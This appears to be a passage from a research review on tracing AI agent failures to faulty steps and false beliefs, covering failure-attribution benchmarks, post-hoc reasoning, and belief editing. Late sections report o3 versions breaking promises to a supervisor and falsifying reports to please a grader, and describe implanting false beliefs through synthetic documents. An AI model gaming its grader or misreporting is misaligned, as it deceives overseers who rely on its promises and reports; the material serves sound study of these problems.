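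In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned that the volume tool might be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100. The steering came first, and the false belief about the tool appeared as a justification for using it. Someone who read the reasoning would naturally try to correct that belief.

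In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) got similar results when they steered five small models towards wrong answers. When judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, a model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, so there was no false premise to correct.

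Steering is artificial, and both teams continued it while the models wrote their reasoning. Their experiments therefore show that a decision can produce a false reason, but not how often this happens in normal use. Cox and colleagues also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. An investigator can still guard against the problem by asking the model about the stated belief in a separate conversation. If the model describes Messi correctly there, a false belief about him probably did not cause the wrong answer.

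Cox and colleagues also found that, on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, removing the reasoning changed at most about a fifth of the models' answers, while replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of them for every model. Misleading text could therefore change answers that mostly did not depend on the original reasoning. So when an edit such as an inserted mistake changes an action, it shows that the text can influence the model, but does not prove that the original text produced the original action.

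### Judging which step mattered

Rerunning a model many times from every sentence is expensive, so it would be useful if a reader could pick out the important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on solutions to mathematics problems. They defined a step's importance as its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

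To estimate these probabilities, they reran the model 50 times from each point. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. The two sentences look similar, but the second uncovered a sign error in those coordinates.

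The advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards its final answer or away from it, which the KL divergence does not. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In a small model that was not using its extended reasoning mode, only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential.

Language models were poor at finding these steps from the text. Even the best judge scored only a ninth to a sixth of the maximum that noise in the reruns allowed. The researchers then trained models for the task. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps these models ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in solutions with a wrong answer, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in correct solutions.

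That is encouraging for anyone investigating a failure, but it may overstate how well a reader can find a false belief. In wrong solutions, the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its answer, which is easy to recognise but doesn't show why the answer was wrong.

A low advantage does not prove that a step was unnecessary either. Du and colleagues point out that if a model reliably works out part of a problem correctly, writing that part down will not change its chance of success, even though the solution depends on it. The same applies to a false belief that a model holds consistently. Suppose the folder agent writes that a backup exists in every rerun, and deletes the folder in 90 per cent of them. The probability of deletion is 90 per cent both before and after the sentence, so the sentence's advantage is zero. If telling the agent that there is no backup reduces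 the rate to 10 per cent, most of the deletions depended on the belief. Repeated resampling would also have trouble detecting this, because it would produce no runs without the belief for comparison. Investigators therefore have a greater need to test a false belief by supplying the truth when the agent holds it firmly.

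## Benchmarks for finding the faulty step in a failed run

Someone investigating a failure often has only the record of a single run and cannot rerun the agent hundreds of times, as researchers did in the resampling experiments. Researchers have built benchmarks that give a reader, human or machine, the full log of what the agents wrote and did, and test whether the reader can name the step that caused the failure.

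### The decisive error

Suppose the folder agent's run went as follows:

1. The agent reports that the disk is 95 per cent full, when the true figure is 92.
2. It opens the backup log and mistakes last month's entry for last night's.
3. It writes that the photographs are backed up.
4. It deletes the folder.
5. It tries to restore a photograph, and fails.

The first mistake is in step 1, but correcting it would not have saved the photographs, because the disk was nearly full either way. The failure becomes obvious only in step 5. The decisive error is in step 2, since an agent that had read the date correctly would have kept the folder. Correcting step 3 would also have saved the photographs, but step 2 is earlier.

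Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

"Adjusted" should mean that the later steps change only in response to the correction. If it meant that every later step became correct, step 1 would count as decisive, because fixing its disk figure would also make the agent read the log properly. The definition also assumes that one correction is enough to save the run. If a run contains two independent mistakes that would each have ruined it, no single step is decisive.

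### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns working on a task. The tasks were real-world questions that often required web searches or other tools. Of these runs, 126 came from systems that an algorithm had assembled, and each had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some had more than 100 steps.

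Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the agent most responsible, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed these until everyone agreed. They then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run.

The researchers tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows the average of the results with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task.

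| Method | Right agent, algorithm-built teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, averaging 53.5 per cent accuracy overall. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, but it averaged only 14.2 per cent and barely beat random guessing on the short runs. On the longest runs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

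An approximate answer can still save an investigator time. On the Magentic-One runs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the experts' choice 43 per cent of the time.

### Following the dependencies between steps

Several methods from 2026 look at how each step uses the results of earlier ones. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, illustrate theirs with a run in which agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. They answered five, but the correct answer was six. The method has four stages:

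1. **Link the steps.** A language model records which steps used which earlier results. In this run, step 12 retrieved a ranking, step 16 used it to compare the lists, and step 19 gave the count.
2. **List the suspects.** The model marks every step that may conflict with the task or the evidence.
3. **Trace each suspect.** The model works out where the suspect step got its information, and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error. The wrong count in step 19 came from the comparison in step 16.
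4. **Choose the decisive step.** The model judges whether the agent could have acted correctly at each suspect step, and whether this would have saved the run.

Step 12 retrieved a correct ranking, with *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but step 16 left out *Demon Slayer* and included *Wonder Woman 1984*. Deng and colleagues' method therefore chose step 16 as the faulty step, as the experts had. Like algorithmic debugging, it traced a wrong result back to a step that had correct inputs.

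*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also labels the links between steps. If a later step only builds on a bad result, the method attributes the failure to the earlier step. If a later step corrects an error, the method drops that error as a possible cause. The model also describes how the task should be done before it reads the agents' intermediate steps, so that their reasoning does not mislead it. Removing the labels reduced step accuracy by 4.7 points on the short runs and 3.4 points on the Magentic-One runs.

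Rafi and colleagues define the cause of a failure as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to prevent the failure, which allows for runs with two independent mistakes. In practice, they mostly look for a single step.

### Later steps that look worse than the mistake

After a mistake, an agent may produce error messages and failed retries that look worse than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, correct for this without training on labelled steps. They first score how unusual each step looks in a language model's internal activity, compared with steps from other failed runs. They then add part of the scores of the later steps that depend on it:

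new score = own score + γ × average score of dependent steps

The average gives more weight to steps that depend more strongly on the one being scored. As an invented example, suppose the wrong click scores 2.0 and the steps that depend on it average 2.4, while a failed retry scores 2.5 and the steps that depend on it average 0.5. If γ is 0.5, the new scores are 3.2 for the click and 2.75 for the retry, so the click now ranks first. The method still needs some labels, because the researchers used a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ.

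General-purpose models have also improved. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested recent models with simple prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

| Method or model | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues, best results | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, using Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
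| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |

Deng and colleagues report combined results for all 184 runs, 52.7 per cent for the step and 72.3 per cent for the agent. Weighting GPT-5.6 Terra's two results by the number of runs of each kind gives about 47 per cent. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they used only 28 Magentic-One runs, so one run changes the score by 3.6 points and the differences between the best methods are uncertain.

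Tracing dependencies still seems to help. GLM-5.2 found the faulty step in 52.7 per cent of runs with Deng and colleagues' method, and in 17.9 per cent when it read the whole log at once.

Zheng and colleagues also used probes to look for the answer inside small models. On the short runs, Qwen 7B correctly identified the faulty step at most 14.3 per cent of the time, but a probe of its internal activity did so 47.6 per cent of the time. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced its answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2 per cent.

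They conclude that models contain information about the faulty step that the models fail to report. But the probe was trained on labelled runs, so it may instead have learned what faulty steps usually look like. It could then find many of them even if the model had not worked out what went wrong.

### Errors inserted by researchers

Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

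Deng and colleagues found the faulty step in 80.3 per cent of the 300 runs they tested, but reading the whole log at once still found it in 69.7 per cent. The same model had found it in 17.9 per cent of runs on the original benchmark, so inserted errors are apparently much easier to find than natural ones.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it could not compare a step with the rest of the run. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs from one Who&When Pro system and in 95.2 per cent of runs from another. GPT-4.1 found it in only 58.8 per cent of the first system's runs. In one of those runs, an agent claimed that a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book was not there. The classifier could pick out the faulty step from its wording, without comparing the two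 steps as a person would.

In the first system, the agents' written reasoning stopped straight after the inserted error, which was another clue to the error's location. Models trained on the system's labels scored nearly 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so the problem mainly affects models trained on such labels.

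A third benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted and natural errors. A word-based classifier found 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 per cent respectively. The two groups also contain different kinds of task, which explains part of the gap.

### Disagreement about the faulty step

Natural failures need human labels, and experts often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 failed runs. The experts disagreed about the faulty steps in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

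In and colleagues argue that models score low on Who&When largely because the benchmark accepts only one answer. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers covered the experts' different views well. However, some of the improvement may come from the task being easier. An expert's opinion that a step was unwise also does not prove that a better step would have saved the run.

Agreement between annotators varies with the material and the question. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators looked for the first false step in written reasoning, whether or not it was decisive. Their agreement was 0.859 on whether there was an error, but only 0.434 on where it was. Agreement was higher in *TrajAudit* (2026), where annotators of coding runs reached 0.78 on the decisive step, after correcting for chance. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators finalised a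 label only when they all agreed. The Who&When experts settled their uncertain labels in the same way, so the final labels in both benchmarks don't show how uncertain the annotators were.

Replacing the suspect step and continuing the run would be a better test than more discussion. *TrajAudit* does this with corrected plans and code, but notes that success does not prove that the step was the only cause. Such tests are often impractical for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file to try again. Deng and colleagues and Rafi and colleagues therefore have a language model judge whether a correction would have worked, without trying it.

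### Correcting a reasoning error once its location is known

Replacing a step is much easier in written reasoning, which has no effects outside the text. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 model in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. In one of the simple tasks, the model had to sort four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was, but GPT-4, the best of five models, was right only 52.9 per cent of the time.

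To test correction separately, the researchers kept PaLM 2's reasoning up to the mistake and had it generate that step again, up to eight times, until the step was different. The model then continued to a new answer. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
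| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Completing bracket sequences | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, although most wrong answers stayed wrong. One successful rerun is weak evidence that an investigator has found the decisive step, because the random column shows that some failed runs succeed when retried from almost any step.

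The model did not learn what was false about its original step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) calls the result unsurprising, because continuing from correct reasoning takes the same skills as solving the problem in the first place. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what happens when someone corrects a belief.

Newer models still show part of this pattern. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first mistake in a student's solution even when they were given a correct one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested eight models that wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts, and the stronger ones located their own errors more precisely.

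In *MMErroR* (2026), models answered questions about images after seeing a faulty chain of reasoning. Marking the wrong step helped every model a little, but naming the type of error helped more, especially for the strongest models. The type of error may be harder to identify than the step. Deng and colleagues' method found the faulty step in 80.3 per cent of the Who&When Pro runs but named the type correctly in only 41.0 per cent.

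Even an imperfect diagnosis can help with later tasks. When Deng and colleagues added their method's feedback to a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 points.

### From a faulty step to a false belief

Identifying the faulty step doesn't show whether a false belief caused it. In the film example, the agent may have misread the ranking and believed that *Wonder Woman 1984* was tenth, or it may have read the ranking correctly and made a slip while writing out the list. The label "step 16" fits both cases, but only the first involves a false belief to correct.

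In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) labelled the beliefs themselves. They gave models interactive puzzles in a web browser, such as predicting where a falling block would land, and studied all 293 failed attempts by three models on one set of puzzles. After reading a sample, they concluded that each failure came from one decisive wrong belief. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled that belief in every attempt, and one of the researchers agreed with 92 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50.

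| What the model did in its reasoning | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Questioned the wrong belief | 89.4% |
| Worked out most or all of the right solution, with evidence | 19.8% |
| Gave up the wrong belief | 7.5% |
| Switched to the correct belief | 6.5% |

In 68 per cent of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models worked out the right solution in only 58 attempts, and in 36 of those they went back to their first, wrong belief. In one of those, the model calculated where the block would land but submitted its first guess because it was unsure how far the block would fall. Models that switched to the correct belief almost always did so because the screen showed that they could no longer solve the puzzle.

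Ding and colleagues counted only failed attempts, so these figures do not measure how often reasoning corrects false beliefs. A model that corrected its belief early enough would probably have solved the puzzle, and its attempt would not have counted. But the figures describe the runs an investigator is likely to examine, and in those runs a model's doubts about a belief are poor evidence that it stopped relying on that belief.

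The models also made other false statements to support the first one. In 74 per cent of attempts, they described details that were not on the screen. Correcting one of these details might achieve little if the model had invented it to defend an earlier belief. Ding and colleagues did not test this by correcting beliefs and rerunning the attempts, so the label "decisive" is based on reading the record.

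Of 380 failures by three stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, 57.1 per cent were attributed to misreading the screen. False beliefs about what is visible may be less common in tasks that do not depend on spatial understanding.

### How the form of an explanation affects human feedback

In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could repair wrong answers by criticising the explanations behind them. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation, then answered using only the question and that explanation. The explanations came in five formats, such as quotations from the source text or a series of smaller questions.

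Participants saw a model's explanation that had led to a wrong answer. They identified the faulty step, described the error and suggested a change without revealing the right answer. The model then revised its explanation and answered again.

| Format of the explanation | General questions corrected | Medical questions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentences from the text | 29.7% | 15.0% |
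| Quotations with a conclusion drawn from each | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Step-by-step plan with fixed operations | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Smaller questions | 36.5% | 14.3% |
| Decision tree | 37.5% | 17.1% |

The fixed plan worked best for general questions and worst for medical ones, perhaps because it left little room for comments such as "the study had no control group". Participants found the relevant-sentences format easiest to comment on, but those comments corrected the fewest answers to general questions.

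Even when the model followed the feedback, its answer often remained wrong. On medical questions where the explanation consisted of relevant sentences, 71.0 per cent of the revised explanations included the requested change, but only 15.0 per cent of the new answers were right. The study did not check whether participants had found the decisive error, so the difference could be due to participants misidentifying the error or to the model's remaining mistakes.

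## Belief editing: correcting the belief inside the model

Belief editing changes the model's weights to correct a false belief that an investigator has identified, so the correction should apply in every later conversation. The investigator could instead tell the agent the truth, but that correction lasts only as long as the agent can see it, in the conversation or in a stored memory like TeachMe's.

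Belief editing suits false beliefs learned in training better than mistakes about a single situation. Suppose the folder agent learned in training that a popular backup program copies every folder, when in fact the program skips photographs. The agent would make the same mistake on every laptop with that program, and one change to its weights could prevent all of these mistakes. If the agent instead misread last night's backup log, its mistake concerns one log on one computer, and changing the weights would be pointless.

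### Working back from a wrong answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, ran the whole procedure from wrong answer to corrected belief. In their example, a question asks whether a koala, a horned viper, a gyrfalcon or a sloth has the best camouflage in the Sahara. The answer is the viper, but OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, chose the gyrfalcon, which lives in the Arctic. The method then works as follows:

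1. Write out the question, a gap for the fact that solves it, and the model's wrong answer.
2. Have the model fill the gap. OLMo wrote that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand.
3. Do the same with the right answer, to get a fact that supports it.
4. Train the model to make the false fact less likely and the true one more likely.

Filling the gap takes a special search. A model that writes freely may produce something plausible that has little to do with its answer, while one that aims only at the answer may write nonsense. The search therefore looks for the fact b that maximises

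P(b | question) × P(answer | question, b)

As an invented example, suppose OLMo would write "deserts are sandy" with probability 0.2, and this would lead to "gyrfalcon" with probability 0.1. It would write the claim about the gyrfalcon's camouflage with probability 0.05, but this would lead to "gyrfalcon" with probability 0.9. The products are 0.02 and 0.045, so the search ranks the camouflage claim higher.

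The search builds the fact piece by piece. At each point it takes the most likely continuations, completes the sentence with each, and checks how probable the answer would then be. As the sentence progresses, the search gives less weight to plausibility and more to the answer. The shift is small with Niwa and colleagues' settings, where the weight on plausibility falls from about 57 per cent at the start of the sentence to about 43 per cent at the end.

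The last step uses the model's loss, L, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Here, training changes the weights to increase

L(false fact and wrong answer) − 0.5 × L(true fact and right answer)

Increasing the first term makes the false fact less likely, and because of the minus sign, the true fact becomes more likely.

### Correcting the belief or only the answer

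For comparison, Niwa and colleagues applied the same kind of training to the answers alone. The table gives OLMo's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Questions | Before | After correcting answers | After correcting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions it first got wrong | 0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Training questions it first got right | 100% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| All training questions | 93.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
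| Held-out questions | 42.9% | 39.6% | 46.2% |

Correcting OLMo's answers fixed more of its original errors than correcting its beliefs did, but it also introduced more new ones. OLMo at first got roughly 4,800 of about 70,000 training questions wrong. Correcting its answers fixed about 4,500 of these errors but made about 4,000 right answers wrong. Correcting its beliefs fixed about 4,200 and made about 2,500 right answers wrong.

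The difference between correcting answers and correcting beliefs is clearer on held-out questions. Niwa and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions. In all nine combinations, correcting answers lowered held-out accuracy, by 2.3 to 6.9 points, while correcting beliefs raised it, by 2.0 to 4.2 points. Correcting answers repaired more of the original errors than correcting beliefs did in only one combination, OLMo on HotpotQA.

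A third method looked for the training text that had most influenced each wrong answer and suppressed that text. For the gyrfalcon, it picked the statement that deserts contain very little food, which is true and does not explain the error. Suppressing such texts never raised held-out accuracy by more than 0.3 points and usually lowered it, probably because the models needed the same facts for other questions.

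These results fit the case for correcting a belief instead of penalising the mistake it led to.

### Did the models hold these beliefs?

The method's main weakness is that the generated fact may not be something the model believes. The model already has its wrong answer when it writes the fact, and the search favours facts that make that answer likely. OLMo may have chosen the gyrfalcon because it associates falcons with deserts, then made up the claim about camouflage to justify the choice. Entailer has the same problem, since it can build a proof for almost any answer.

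Niwa and colleagues don't describe a separate check that the models accepted the generated facts. For example, they could have started a new conversation and asked OLMo where gyrfalcons live. They also acknowledge that no human judged whether the facts were plausible as beliefs.

They do report that only 20 to 32 per cent of the wording of the false facts matched the models' original training data, compared with 56 to 80 per cent for paraphrases of real training texts. They conclude that the models had formed new beliefs by combining what they had read. But we would also expect a low match if the models had invented the facts on the spot.

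Another difficulty is that the training suppressed the wrong answer together with the false fact, so the experiment compares training on answers alone with training on answers plus explanations. Explanations might help whether or not they state a real belief, and Niwa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models learn more efficiently from examples with explanations. A useful control would pair each wrong answer with a false statement that the model rejects when asked. If training on those pairs worked equally well, the gains would not depend on finding the right belief.

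One comparison suggests that the choice of text matters. On HotpotQA, Niwa and colleagues replaced their search with an after-the-fact explanation, in which the model stated what one would need to know to reach its answer. Training on these explanations sometimes repaired more of the original errors, but overall accuracy was lower than with the search. So the explanation a model gives most readily may be a poor target for correction, even when it leads to the same wrong answer.

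All three models had about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and they answered questions rather than taking actions. The experiment is good evidence that training on a stated false fact can generalise better than training on the answer alone, but much weaker evidence that the stated fact caused the error.

### Editing a single fact

Niwa and colleagues' training can change any of a model's weights, but other methods target a small part of the network. The best known is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats one block of weights, W, as a lookup table. The key k, a list of numbers representing a subject, retrieves the value v, a list representing the information the model stores about that subject, so Wk = v.

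To make the same key retrieve a new value v*, an editor can add a correction to the table. In simplified form,

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v*, so the subject's key now retrieves the new value. A key at right angles to k retrieves the same value as before, but a key similar to k retrieves a somewhat different one. Editing the model's belief about the gyrfalcon's habitat could therefore affect its beliefs about other falcons. ROME limits this by accounting for how the model represents many other subjects.

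Researchers usually check an edit in three ways. If they changed the model's answer to "Paris is located in", they test that exact prompt, a rewording such as "Paris is situated in", and a neighbouring fact that should stay the same, such as the location of Marseille.

### Finding where a model stores a fact

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose which layer of the network to edit. One model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers this probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy the activity of one part of the network from the original run into the noisy run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that part carried information about the fact.

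*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the place where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The paper tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. At ROME's usual layer, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, there was almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success.

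The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Most of the variation probably came from the last layer, because edits at every other layer tested achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible change. Results were similar for other editing methods, models and sets of facts.

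Editing can change a model's answer at places where tracing does not find the original fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the belief was stored. It also does not prove that the old belief caused a bad action, and the same is true of edits to a model's written reasoning.

### Consequences of a changed belief

A correction is of little use if it changes only the belief it targets. If the folder agent learns that the backup program skips photographs, it should also stop telling users that they can safely wipe a laptop after a backup, and it should expect the backup to take up less space. Roi Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects in 2023 and found that edits often failed to produce them.

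AlphaEdit, a newer method for editing weights directly, has the same problem. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested it by breaking each false story into single statements and editing them into the model one by one. The edits often worked for one aspect or consequence of the story, but the model did not use the new facts consistently in related tasks.

Sometimes nobody can say what the consequences of an edit should be. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model could then conclude either that the Earth's year has a different length or that something else keeps the year the same. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues raised this as a general problem of rational belief revision, because a request to change one belief does not settle which others should change with it. Duhem and Quine described the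 same difficulty for experimenters.

The problem is less serious when the new belief is true, because investigators can check the related facts instead of inventing them. Researchers who implant a false law of gravity have to make up how the rest of physics would work under it. An investigator correcting a belief about a backup program can test the program to find out whether it also skips videos.

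### Training on synthetic documents

Rowan Wang and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, called synthetic document finetuning. Instead of editing one statement, they trained a model on thousands of invented documents that all take the new fact for granted. Slocum and colleagues used a version with the following steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
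2. Have a language model plan many kinds of document set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then write and revise them.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply a model held the implanted belief. One such belief was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To see whether the belief affected related tasks, they had the model write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. They also tested whether the belief survived when they told the model that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against the belief. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally as it did true statements.

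| Method | Related tasks | When challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the fact in the prompt | Usually used the fact | Often gave it up |
| Editing the weights directly | Mostly did not use it | Did not hold it reliably |
| Training on documents | Usually used the fact | Usually kept it, unless it was absurd |

Document training was the only method that did well on both tests. It worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. For instance, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Someone who tested that model in only one of these ways would have misjudged what it believed.

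Probe results were also mixed. An ordinary truth probe usually classified the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, and it caught most of them, missing only some plausible claims about recent events. They note that a difference in representation does not prove that the model disbelieves the claims, because the probe may have picked up on the style of the invented documents.

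Giving the model more time to think rarely removed a false belief. When Slocum and colleagues told a reasoning model to look for contradictions in what it knew, it mentioned that 350 °F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F. Similarly, in the failed puzzle attempts in *TuringSpace*, models often questioned a wrong belief but seldom gave it up. An agent with a false belief in its weights may therefore need correction from outside, even if it checks its reasoning carefully.

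Nearly all of this research implants false beliefs, while an investigator wants to replace a false belief with a true one. That may be easier, since a true belief is consistent with the other things the model has learned. But a false belief that appears throughout the original training data could still be hard to replace.

### Acting on a fact without believing it

Document training needs a new run for every new fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked place in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, and then tested it on facts it had not seen in training.

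An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. But when a user said twice that the fact was wrong, the model trained on 10,000 facts conceded more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

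Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. The scores improved, but the researchers warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. A check of the model's internal activity found no sign that it was treating the facts as false, which is some evidence of real belief. Still, they conclude that behaviour alone cannot prove a model believes something. Likewise, an investigator who trains an agent to state the right reason should not then use that statement as evidence that the correction worked.

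### From edited beliefs to actions

With belief editing, researchers can test whether a belief causes an action by changing the belief and watching what the agent does. Samuel Marks and colleagues took this approach in a 2025 study on auditing models for hidden objectives. They trained a language model on documents about the preferences of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The language model then behaved in line with those preferences.

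*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a controlled experiment based on this idea. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish its coding assignment.

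The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one on documents saying that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents saying the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
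|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's belief about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. These results are some of the clearest evidence that changing a belief in a model's weights can change what the model does.

Teaching the late version that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, but it does not follow that a false belief was the problem. Before the document training, this version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, so it seems to have been trying to please the grader. It would presumably break its next promise if it learned that the grader doesn't reward honesty. The edit changed the action by changing what the model thought would earn a reward, but the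 model remained indifferent to the promise.

Højmark and colleagues trained opposite beliefs because their early experiments, which changed the model's belief about only one party's preferences, had given misleading results. In those experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents stating that EU law favours a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want the same style, and adopted it. Its behaviour therefore changed through a second belief that the researchers had not meant to change. Similarly, telling the folder agent that a backup program skips photographs could make it doubt the program altogether, and it might then keep files that have good backups.

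To check the improved method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, although the model trained to please the user sometimes seemed to favour the grader.

### Beliefs that the agent does not use

A model can also learn a fact and fail to use it. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, published in May 2026, Højmark and Scheurer describe models that stated the implanted fact when asked about it but reasoned and acted on a task as if they had never learned it. The task did not prompt them to recall the fact.

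Training on documents that resembled the task helped. For example, when the test involved rewriting a particular kind of program, documents about rewriting such programs worked better than general statements about coding rules. To correct the folder agent, an investigator would probably need documents about people clearing space on laptops, not just a description of what the backup program copies. Asking the agent whether the program copies photographs would not adequately test the correction.

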